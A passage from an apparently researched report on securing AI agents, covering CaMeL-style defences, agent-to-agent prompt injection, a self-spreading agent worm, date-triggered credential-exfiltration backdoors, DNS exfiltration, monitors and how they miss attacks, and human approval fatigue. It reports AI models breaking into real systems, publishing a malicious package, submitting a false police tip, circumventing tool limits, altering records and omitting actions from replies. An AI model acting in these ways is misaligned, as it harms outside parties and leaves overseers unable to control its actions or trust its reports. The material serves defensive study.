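Google DeepMind's CaMeL goes further and restricts what the planning model can read. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split an agent between two language models. The privileged model reads the user's request and decides what to do, but never reads outside data. The quarantined model reads the outside data but can't use tools.

Suppose a user asks for a Slack message to Julie summarising all job applicants. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the records, passes them to the quarantined model for a summary, and sends the result to Julie. If an applicant's record contains hidden instructions to email a copy to an outside address, the quarantined model may follow them. The attack can corrupt the summary, but it can't change where the summary goes, because the quarantined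 model can't send anything and the program has no step that sends an email.

Fixing the steps in advance doesn't protect the data that the steps use. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, an attacker could still redirect the planned payment by changing the account number on the bill. CaMeL therefore tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter, which runs the program, checks these tags against security policies before each tool call. A policy might refuse any payment to an account number taken from an untrusted document.

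*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests CaMeL without any of these data policies. The tests used a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work, with 949 attacked runs for each of five models. CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6% to 0.4%). GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might succeed.

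CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, their average completion rate fell by 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average fall was 13.4 points.

Every attack that still got through CaMeL exploited a confused deputy. In a separate demonstration with the job applicants, three agents, each running CaMeL, divided the work. The coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's instructions, including the attacker's hidden text, and emailed the applicants' data to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

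The proposed remedy is to send instructions and data separately, so that the receiving agent's planning model never reads the data. No attack succeeded against this version. It lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL with and without a set of data policies on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. They also tested Randori, their own agent, which enforces similar policies through an interpreter whose security properties they proved by computer. They gave each system every task three times:

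| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacked runs in which the attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 432 of 432 |

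The policies look like a poor tradeoff for CaMeL here, since they stopped a handful of attacks and cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. They stopped so few partly because about two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool that the planned program would never call, so CaMeL usually defeated those attacks without any policy. But the attacks were all prompt injections against clean models, and the tradeoff looks quite different if the planning model itself may be backdoored.

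### When the planning model is backdoored

None of these results measures protection against a backdoor in the model's weights. Shi and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker can't change the model or its system prompt. Still, the designs show which protections should work even if the model has such a backdoor.

CaMeL's separation of planning from data helps only with some triggers. If the trigger is the date 2027-01-01 and it appears in terminal output, the privileged model, which writes the program, never reads it, and the quarantined model has no tools to misuse. But if the harness puts the current date in the privileged model's prompt, that model can write the malicious download into the program. The interpreter would run it as part of the legitimate plan.

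At that point only the policies on tool calls can stop it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension to CaMeL, notes that these policies can block some unsafe calls even if the model's plan is corrupted. Garby and colleagues prove a stronger result for their own system. Even if an attacker fully controls the model, the plan can't exceed the authority the tools' built-in checks allow, as long as the developer has labelled data sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

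The proof has an important exception because Randori's planner can "endorse" untrusted data, or declare it acceptable for a sensitive action. Endorsement helps with ordinary requests such as paying the bill in a file. With MiMo-v2.5, the agent completed 31 of the 48 tasks with endorsement and 26 without it. But a backdoored planner could endorse whatever the attacker wanted, so allowing endorsement requires trusting the planner.

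Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. When a step that depends on secret information changes a variable, CaMeL marks that variable as secret. But if the secret causes the program to skip that step, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. Gaps like this matter more when the planner is backdoored, because the planner writes the program.

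Progent's permission rules can constrain a backdoored agent if a person or a clean model writes them. If the backdoored model writes its own rules, it can include the permission it needs to misbehave, and only a careful reviewer would stop it.

| Protection | If the planning model is backdoored |
|---|---|
| Written warning in the prompt | The model can ignore it |
| CaMeL's separation of planning from data | Helps only if the trigger is in data the planner doesn't read |
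| CaMeL's policies on tool calls | Survive, apart from gaps in the policies or the tracking |
| Progent's rules, written by the same model | Unreliable without outside review |
| Progent's rules, written by a person or a clean model | Survive, apart from mistakes in the rules |
| Sandbox and network limits | Survive, apart from flaws in the sandbox |

A company that worries about backdoors should therefore rely most on fixed policies, sandboxes and network limits, although these interfere with legitimate work more often than other defences do.

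### Five conditions for a data leak

Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold before a backdoored agent can leak data:

$$\text{leak} \Rightarrow S \wedge T \wedge A \wedge E \wedge R.$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and". The letters stand for access to a secret, the trigger, authority to act, egress and a receiver who can read the result. All five hold for the coding agent as the company first set it up:

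| Condition | In the example | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | The agent can read source code and cloud keys | Keep the keys in the broker and show the agent only the repository it needs |
| Trigger | The date appears in a log | Very little, without knowing the trigger |
| Authority | The shell runs whatever the model writes | Replace the shell with narrow tools |
| Egress | The machine can reach any server and send email | Allow only approved addresses and recipients |
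| Receiver | The attacker controls a server | Very little, since the server belongs to someone else |

Removing any one of the five stops the leak. The company has little control over the trigger and the receiver, but it can deal with the other three through ordinary engineering. The agent can't do its job without seeing some source code, so egress is probably the best place to start. The company could then remove the cloud keys, in case it has missed a route.

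Sandboxes often leave open a route by which data can get out. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) showed that name lookups, which computers use to find a server's address, can carry data out of a sandbox that blocks all other traffic. It also showed that answering lookups only for approved names closes this route. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built a backdoored agent that leaked stored user data through what looked like ordinary document searches. They say a strict list of approved services reduces this risk. But data can also leave through an approved service if anyone can open an account there and the agent can upload to it, so the broker should check the operation as well as the address.

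The Frontier Model Forum recommends considering what practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. It advises against giving one agent all three. That is sensible against prompt injection, but a backdoor in a model's weights can cause misbehaviour without untrusted content. An agent that reads only trusted documents could still leak them if it had a way to send them out. For a model of uncertain origin, it is safer not to combine private data with open egress.

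Matsuoka's conditions apply only to leaks. An agent can delete a repository without egress or a receiver, so the company also needs to limit what the agent can change and keep backups that the agent can't reach.

### Sandboxes, warnings and a worm

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) directly compared written warnings with enforced limits on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, with over 40,000 active installations. The attack was a worm, a program that copies itself from one system to the next. It got an agent to save malicious instructions in the agent's own start-up file. At the next session, the agent followed them and then tried to get other agents to save them too. The saved instructions were a stored implant, and starting a new session was enough to trigger the payload.

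The whole infection chain succeeded in 65% of trials on the four models used to test defences. Zhang and colleagues tried three levels of written warning, taken from advice published by OpenClaw users. General advice to be careful lowered the rate to 55%. Telling the agent to treat outside messages as data rather than instructions lowered it to 53%. The most specific warning, never to change its own files on instructions from a message or plugin, lowered it to 37%. The agents often read the warning and the attacker's instructions in the same file, gave them equal authority, and followed the attacker's because they were more concrete.

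OpenClaw's built-in controls did much better, but only one of them stopped the worm from spreading:

| Defence | Instructions saved | Payload ran | Worm passed on | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| List of allowed shell commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The command list's zero in the last column is misleading. The list blocked the payload, but the agents still saved the worm's instructions and passed them on, because OpenClaw writes files through a separate tool that the list doesn't cover. This is a failure of complete mediation. An infected agent would have looked harmless until someone relaxed the list or the attacker found a payload that didn't need the shell.

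The sandbox worked because it also applied to the file-writing tool. Any changes to the start-up file went into a temporary copy, which the sandbox discarded when the session ended. The result doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so Zhang and colleagues needed only a few trials to confirm it.

We shouldn't expect the same zero for the coding agent, because the worm needed its instructions to survive until the next session, whereas a weight backdoor is there in every session. Even if a sandbox discarded the agent's files at the end of the night, it could still let a script send them out at midnight. For that attack, the important parts of the sandbox are its network rules and the files the company puts inside it.

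OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, according to the documentation Matsuoka checked in August 2026. Few users seem to turn it on. Zhang and colleagues collected 104 public OpenClaw configuration files in April 2026. Of the 82 they could analyse, none had the sandbox on and only three restricted shell commands. But 51 controlled who could connect to the agent, so many of these users had thought about security. Controlling connections does nothing against an implant already inside the agent. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but the sandbox is also off for anyone who keeps the default.

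Hermes Agent, a product similar to OpenClaw, scans new plugins for dangerous commands, and its scanner blocked the original worm every time. Zhang and colleagues then reworded the payloads, and all the new versions passed. The adapted attack succeeded in 57% of trials on the most compliant model, compared with 91% for the plugin version of the attack on OpenClaw. Although the scanner is run by ordinary software, it is a judgement-based safeguard because it has to recognise an attack from its wording.

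### What the restrictions cost

Restrictions work best when a company can predict what the agent will need. CaMeL has to plan the whole task before it reads any outside data, which is impossible if the data determines the steps. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies this as a basic limit of separating a planning model from untrusted content. Coding agents often run into this limit, because they can't know how to fix a failing test until they read the error message.

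*AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks that change as the agent works. GPT-4o agents completed far fewer tasks with any of the tested defences than without one, mostly because the defences blocked legitimate steps. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), agents using CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with any model tested. CaMeL also stopped every attack, but an agent that took no actions would have the same result. *AutoDojo* did not repeat the test because CaMeL would have needed extensive new policies for each group of tasks.

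That effort is substantial for companies too. Somebody has to know which tools the agent needs, which addresses each tool contacts and which data is sensitive, and update the rules as the work changes. If the rules are too strict, employees will look for ways around them. Rules are much easier to write for an agent with one narrow job than for a general assistant. Splitting a broad job among several narrow agents can help, as long as they don't pass untrusted text to one another as instructions.

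The software that enforces the rules can also be faulty. Zhang and colleagues cite an OpenClaw bug report in which permanently approving a harmless command also approved the shell program that ran it, and so any other command. Agents also broke out of their restrictions during evaluations in July 2026. But these faults are easier to deal with than a hidden trigger, because a tester can try a forbidden command, see that it runs, and fix the software without knowing anything about the model's weights.

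### Harm within permitted actions

Even perfect enforcement can't stop an agent from doing an allowed task badly. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure payment code for a client in Tibet, the user had asked it to write code. A broker would have detected only an approved tool saving a file of normal size in the right folder. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes that systems such as CaMeL and Progent control which tool calls an agent makes, not whether its reasoning is sound. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product.

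Randori's two failures were of this kind. The user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent was supposed to take its instructions from that file, so the only rule that would have blocked the attack would also have blocked the task.

Least privilege can still reduce the damage. If the coding agent can push changes only to a separate branch and has no key for the live system, a flaw it plants has no effect until someone merges the change. This gives the company time to find the flaw, but the broker can't detect it, because the broker's rules check paths and file sizes, which don't distinguish a subtly insecure function from a sound one.

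## Automated monitoring of the agent's actions

A tool broker checks each call against rules written in advance. An automated monitor can also consider what the user asked for and what the agent has already done, so it has some chance of detecting harmful actions that the agent has permission to take. The drawback is that the company must again rely on judgement, and on a record of what the agent did.

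### What a monitor can read

The coding agent's command on 1 January can leave traces in four places:

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | A command that downloads a script and runs it | What the script does once it is running |
| File changes | Files that the script creates or alters | Files that it only reads, and data that it sends away |
| Network traffic | A connection to an unknown server, and the amount of data | The reason for the connection and, because of encryption, usually the contents |
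| Written reasoning | Possibly, why the model chose the command | Anything the model didn't write down |

The network record has to include name lookups, because the backdoored model that Haryati and Zychlinski built uses them to send out its secret. It then answers the user normally, and when questioned directly in ten trials, it never disclosed what it had done.

Tool calls are probably the best single record for catching a weight backdoor, because the model can't act without making a tool call. But an address in a tool call may not be the real destination. Anthropic found Claude using link shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, and a monitor that reads only the call would see the short link.

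### Rules, statistics and a second model

The simplest monitor applies fixed rules, such as raising an alarm whenever a command uploads the machine's stored passwords. It is fast, and anyone can test it with a harmless imitation of an attack. But it misses anything the rules don't cover, and an attacker who knows the rules can reword the command to evade them.

Statistical anomaly detectors model normal activity and flag departures from it. Haryati and Zychlinski cite 2019 research by Nadler and colleagues that detected even slow leaks through name lookups, using the length, apparent randomness and number of the names. They add that companies rarely run such detectors on developers' computers or agent sandboxes, where a few lookups at the start of a conversation look like routine noise.

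How well a detector catches a backdoor depends heavily on what behaviour it has learned as normal. Haryati and Zychlinski's model leaks a secret in every conversation that gives it a shell, so a detector trained on that agent's own history would probably classify the leak as normal. The coding agent's history before 1 January is clean, so its download should stand out, but so would many harmless commands the first time the agent used them.

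The third kind of monitor is a second language model that acts as a judge. It reads the tool calls alongside the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. Unlike monitors based on patterns or frequencies, a judge can consider whether a customer wanted her record sent to a particular server. But it is slower and more expensive, the text it reads can mislead it, and it may make the same mistakes as the agent if the two models are similar.

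### SilentCall

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier and a judge together against a backdoor much like the coding agent's. When the date in the system prompt reaches 2026, the agent runs the command the user asked for and adds a second one that uploads the user's credentials to the attacker's storage.

They used a language model to generate about 9,000 software-engineering conversations and made two copies of each. One copy gave a year before 2026, while the other gave 2026 and contained the extra upload. The copies were otherwise identical, so the agent's reply to the user never mentioned the upload. They then fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on both sets and trained some versions further with rewards, which produced six backdoored models.

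Each backdoored model made the malicious call on at least 99.6% of 1,000 triggered requests, and on at most 0.6% of requests without the trigger. In 95% to 97% of cases, the model made this call alongside the command the user requested. At the standard setting, no reply mentioned the malicious upload. When the original Qwen models were shown the same upload in their own history, they mentioned it in over 90% of replies. The backdoored models had learned to omit it by copying replies that left it out.

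Pallakonda and colleagues also trained 161 models on different mixtures of data. No model learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but models commonly learned it from about 1,000 or more. Adding clean data did not prevent this, and it helped the attacker hide the backdoor. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger, which makes them much easier to catch.

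The monitor works in two stages. A small classifier first rates every tool call as safe, warning or critical. Its training data consisted of 11,671 labelled calls and didn't include the malicious upload. Critical calls then go to a judge, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. The monitor ran on 10,007 calls:

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Harmless calls flagged | Average delay per call |
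|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges critical calls | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges critical and warning calls | 100% | 4.45% | 764 ms |
| GPT-5 nano judges critical calls | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B judges critical calls | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

Pallakonda and colleagues recommend the second version. If an agent made 1,000 harmless calls overnight, this version would raise about 17 false alarms, compared with 164 for the classifier alone. As in Google's two-stage system, the judge cannot catch an attack that the first stage lets through. It can also make detection worse by clearing real attacks, as the smallest judge did twice.

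The delay would probably be shorter in ordinary use. The percentages imply that nearly a third of the test calls were malicious, and all of those went to the judge. If all calls were harmless, about 16% would go to the judge, and the average delay would fall to roughly 200 ms.

The 100% result is less impressive than it looks because every malicious call contained the same upload. The test shows that the monitor recognises one conspicuous command in thousands of different conversations. Pallakonda and colleagues say that its performance against varied payloads is a separate question. An attacker could hide the keys in a routine commit, which the classifier might rate as safe.

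The choice of payload probably also explains why the monitor did so much better than the guard models in the shop, since no normal coding request involves uploading every credential on the machine.

Two other methods detected the backdoor before use. The first raises the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. At a high temperature, the backdoored models made the malicious call on 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger, while a clean comparison model never did in 12,000 trials. A defender doesn't need to know the trigger to use this method, but the experimenters knew which command to look for. The second method measures how far the model's weights have moved from those of the base model. The backdoored models' weights had moved about 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as those of a clean model trained with the same recipe, so a defender would need to know the recipe to make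 this comparison. Safety benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor.

### Blocking an action or reporting it

SilentCall's monitor checks each call before it runs. Such a monitor has to work quickly, using only what has happened so far, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards can use a larger model and take into account how the steps fit together, but it can't prevent the action. If the coding agent's script sends out the company's cloud keys at midnight and the alert comes in the morning, the attacker will have had the keys for hours before the company can revoke them.

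Even a short delay in detecting a harmful action can be too long to prevent damage. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. The package was available for about an hour (Fortune, 2026), and 15 real systems installed it.

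Anthropic has since added both kinds of monitor, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. Other monitors search the transcripts of finished evaluations. They found misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

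### Eighty-one days

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

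Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

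Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after notifying the police. The paper describes cases involving sensitive forms and shortened links, as well as cases where Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world effect.

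The 81 days show how long a harmful action can go uncorrected when nothing blocks it. They include both detection and reporting, so they don't measure how fast any monitor works. In this case, a spam filter unrelated to Anthropic prevented the worst outcome.

Like accidental conditional misbehaviour, the tip could occur only when the random choice of page produced a form like this one, though nobody had planted a trigger. A monitor would have had difficulty catching it, because filling in a form was the kind of task Claude had been asked to invent and the call was technically ordinary. The monitor would have had to detect that the content was false and that this mattered.

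A rule against submitting any form to an outside website would have stopped the tip without requiring that judgement. Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

The break-ins also took months to discover. The earliest of the first three found happened in April, and Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July. It did not find the fourth, which happened in January, until August. None of the organisations affected by the first three had noticed the break-ins before Anthropic told them. But those evaluations ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses on released models, so the delay was mostly due to a lack of monitoring rather than monitors failing.

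### How far to trust written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning may show why the agent did something, which the other records rarely do. When the rigged chat template hijacked Qwen3-8B, for example, the model's reasoning mentioned the planted instruction, and a monitor could have found that mention.

Pallakonda and colleagues recommend reading the agent's reasoning too, and cite a 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and colleagues whose title includes the phrase "the risks of promoting obfuscation". If a developer trains a model until the monitor no longer flags its reasoning, the model may learn to omit what the monitor would flag and keep misbehaving.

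The Mythos 5 incident shows that a model's reasoning can be full of relevant detail and still mislead a monitor. According to Forkast, the model described its action in its reasoning as "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It went ahead after concluding that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic later ran new reasoning-based monitors on the incidents, they missed this one because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that no real system was at risk.

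Simply comparing the agent's reasoning with its actions would not have helped, because publishing the package was consistent with believing that everything was simulated. Anthropic instead tested the belief in two ways.

It first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each tool call without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the outputs came from a real system than the model had been during the incident.

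Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript after changing the evidence. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, stronger signs that the situation was real should have stopped it. They made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had attacked a real company on the assumption that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its stated reason seems to have influenced its actions.

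The first test suggests that a simple change could improve monitors, with the judge assessing the tool outputs before it reads the agent's explanation. The second test needs many repeated runs, so it is more useful for investigating an incident than for preventing one.

Questioning the agent afterwards is less reliable. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also criticised its first account of the incidents, from July, for making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

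All this concerns models that nobody had tampered with. An attacker who writes the training examples can also write the reasoning in them, and may be able to teach a model innocent-looking reasoning the same way Pallakonda and colleagues taught one silent replies. A backdoor like the coding agent's, which produces its command through a few edited neurons, might not need any reasoning.

Comparing the agent's reply with the log is a more promising check. An unmodified Qwen model usually mentioned the upload, so a logged upload that is missing from the reply is a useful warning sign. Ordinary replies leave out many harmless steps, so a company would have to limit the check to actions that matter, such as uploads, emails and deletions.

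### What developers' figures measure

Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the break-ins. The results for the three main incidents were:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that block actions | Caught the behaviour "reliably" |
| Claude Fable 5's classifiers for cyberattacks | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for Claude Code's auto mode, which block dangerous autonomous actions | Would have blocked two |
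| New monitors that read the reasoning afterwards | Missed Mythos 5 and caught the others |

Three cases are far too few to estimate a monitor's miss rate. If a monitor misses one of the three, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 1% to 91%. Anthropic also developed the live monitors after it knew about these incidents, which gave them an advantage. Replaying attacks can't measure false positives, because none of the cases is harmless.

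Figures from everyday use have the opposite problem. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists how often offline monitoring found different kinds of misbehaviour. As *Reckless Agentic Behavior* gives them, the model circumvented restrictions in under 0.01% of its outputs and transferred data without authorisation in under 0.0002%. To see what such a figure can reveal, let $r$ be the true rate of misbehaviour, $m$ the monitor's miss rate and $q$ its false-positive rate. The share of outputs it flags is

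$$f = r(1-m) + (1-r)q.$$

If $f$ is tiny, $q$ must be tiny too, provided that $f$ includes all raw flags and not only the cases that people confirmed afterwards. But we can infer almost nothing about $m$ from $f$, because the flag rate would be just as low whether the model behaved well or the monitor missed nearly everything.

A developer needs to know about some harmful cases independently of the monitor to estimate its miss rate. Anthropic's search for further break-ins is a small example. Its first search, by an AI agent, covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set in which Claude also had internet access. That set contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million it flagged. This second search found all four known incidents and no others as severe.

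That is encouraging, but finding four known cases still leaves a wide margin of error. The first search also shows that a monitor can miss some cases because it never reads their transcripts, and a test on a prepared set of transcripts won't measure those misses.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

A monitor that reviews the agent's actions afterwards depends on an accurate log. The script that the coding agent downloaded runs with the agent's privileges, so if the agent's account can write to the log file, the script can delete the line that records the download. The log would then show only the night's test repairs.

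Agents can falsify records without an attacker's script. Anthropic has published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. Matsuoka describes a similar danger for backups, where restoring the system may fail or bring back a stored implant if the accounts an agent uses can also change the backups or the recovery settings.

A program outside the sandbox, with its own credentials, should record every call before it runs and send the record to append-only storage. Recording the call first matters because once a script is running, it may be able to cut the connection.

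A company can also make tampering visible by chaining the entries together. Each entry $e_i$ gets a fingerprint that depends on the previous one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i),$$

where $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does. Altering one entry changes every fingerprint after it. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, or simply cut off the end, so the company should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to another machine. The chain can show that somebody changed the log, but it can't recover the missing entry.

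Haryati and Zychlinski recorded name lookups at a gateway that the model couldn't alter, and reconstructed the stolen secret from those records alone. They also recommend planting canary secrets, which are fake credentials that no legitimate task uses. If one appears in outgoing traffic, the company knows that something has leaked, whatever the trigger was. Their model encodes the secret and splits it across several lookups, so the monitor has to put the pieces back together before it can detect the fake credential.

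## Human review

The last of the five layers is a person who approves, checks or investigates what the agent does. She may have information that no monitor has, such as what she meant when she asked the agent to clean up a folder. But she is slow, she gets bored, and she depends on what the software shows her.

### Four jobs

Companies use "human review" for four different jobs:

| Job | What the reviewer sees | What the agent controls |
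|---|---|---|
| Approving single actions | A prompt showing the command | The command and any explanation of it |
| Reviewing finished work | The changed code, test results and a summary | The code, the summary and often the tests |
| Investigating alerts | The alert and the log around it | The commands and reasoning in the log, but not the log itself if another program keeps it |
| Auditing from outside | The records that the developer agrees to share | Very little directly, since the developer controls access |

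On 1 January, a person asked to approve the coding agent's command would see one line with a web address in it, but not the script at that address, which does the damage. A colleague reviewing the finished work might see no trace of the attack, because downloading a script doesn't have to change any file in the repository.

Code review is better suited to catching a flaw planted in a routine commit. All the evidence is in front of the reviewer, but she has to recognise it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge under time pressure whether a model's programs were correct. After training that rewarded the model for human approval, people accepted its incorrect programs about 18 percentage points more often, even though nobody had planted anything in the model. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic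 AI*, warn that a system's explanations may also increase misplaced trust if they don't reflect its real reasons.

### How carefully people approve

The best public figures on how often users approve an agent's actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask the user before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a figure of 97%.

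A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who rejects only the harmful ones will approve 99.99% of all requests. To measure attention, testers have to insert requests that the reviewer should refuse.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They also gave the same commands to auto mode, a classifier that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown:

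| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the auto mode classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have reduced the number of missed commands only from 116 to 110, because the testers caught just 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

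Their attention also declined during a session. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so a developer protecting her own files might do better. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify turning auto mode on by default.

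Many users avoid the permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned permission checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Many had also written standing approval rules. Among active command-line users, 5% had rules that allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which has much the same effect because a Python program can run any command.

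Experience makes people more willing to let the agent run. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes this as giving the agent more freedom without intervening much more. Some of these users have probably switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. Watching is a reasonable way to catch an agent that gradually goes wrong, but a command that sends out a key can finish in a second, before the user can interrupt it.

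### Ignored alerts and automation bias

Hospitals had the same problem long before coding agents existed. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the computer may warn about an allergy or an unsuitable dose, and the doctor can override the warning. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) studied 157,483 such warnings and found that doctors overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers judged that, on average, about half of the overrides were appropriate.

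The averages don't show how much the types of alert differed. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients with kidney problems, but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney ones. The override rate alone therefore doesn't show how well doctors handled each type of alert, and Claude Code's 97% has the same limitation.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms and gave them suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from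 82% to 46%.

A developer who approves a command usually has less evidence than a radiologist, who can see the whole image. The suggestion also comes from the system the developer is supposed to be checking.

### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, one request in 10,000 is harmful, and each decision takes 20 seconds. The daily review time is

$$200 \times 20 \text{ seconds} = 4{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 67 \text{ minutes}.$$

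The reviewer sees a harmful request about once every 50 days, or about once every 56 hours of reviewing. If she catches 5% of them, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, she stops about one every 1,000 days and approves 19 others in that time.

Rarity itself makes people more likely to miss things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A harmful request in this example is a hundred times rarer still. The figures may not carry over from searching images to reading commands, but there is little reason to expect people to do better when reading 10,000 dull prompts.

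Conditional misbehaviour also makes the average misleading, because harmful requests aren't spread evenly over time. The coding agent makes none until 1 January, and by then its reviewer has become used to clicking "approve" after months of harmless requests.

### Reviewing only what matters

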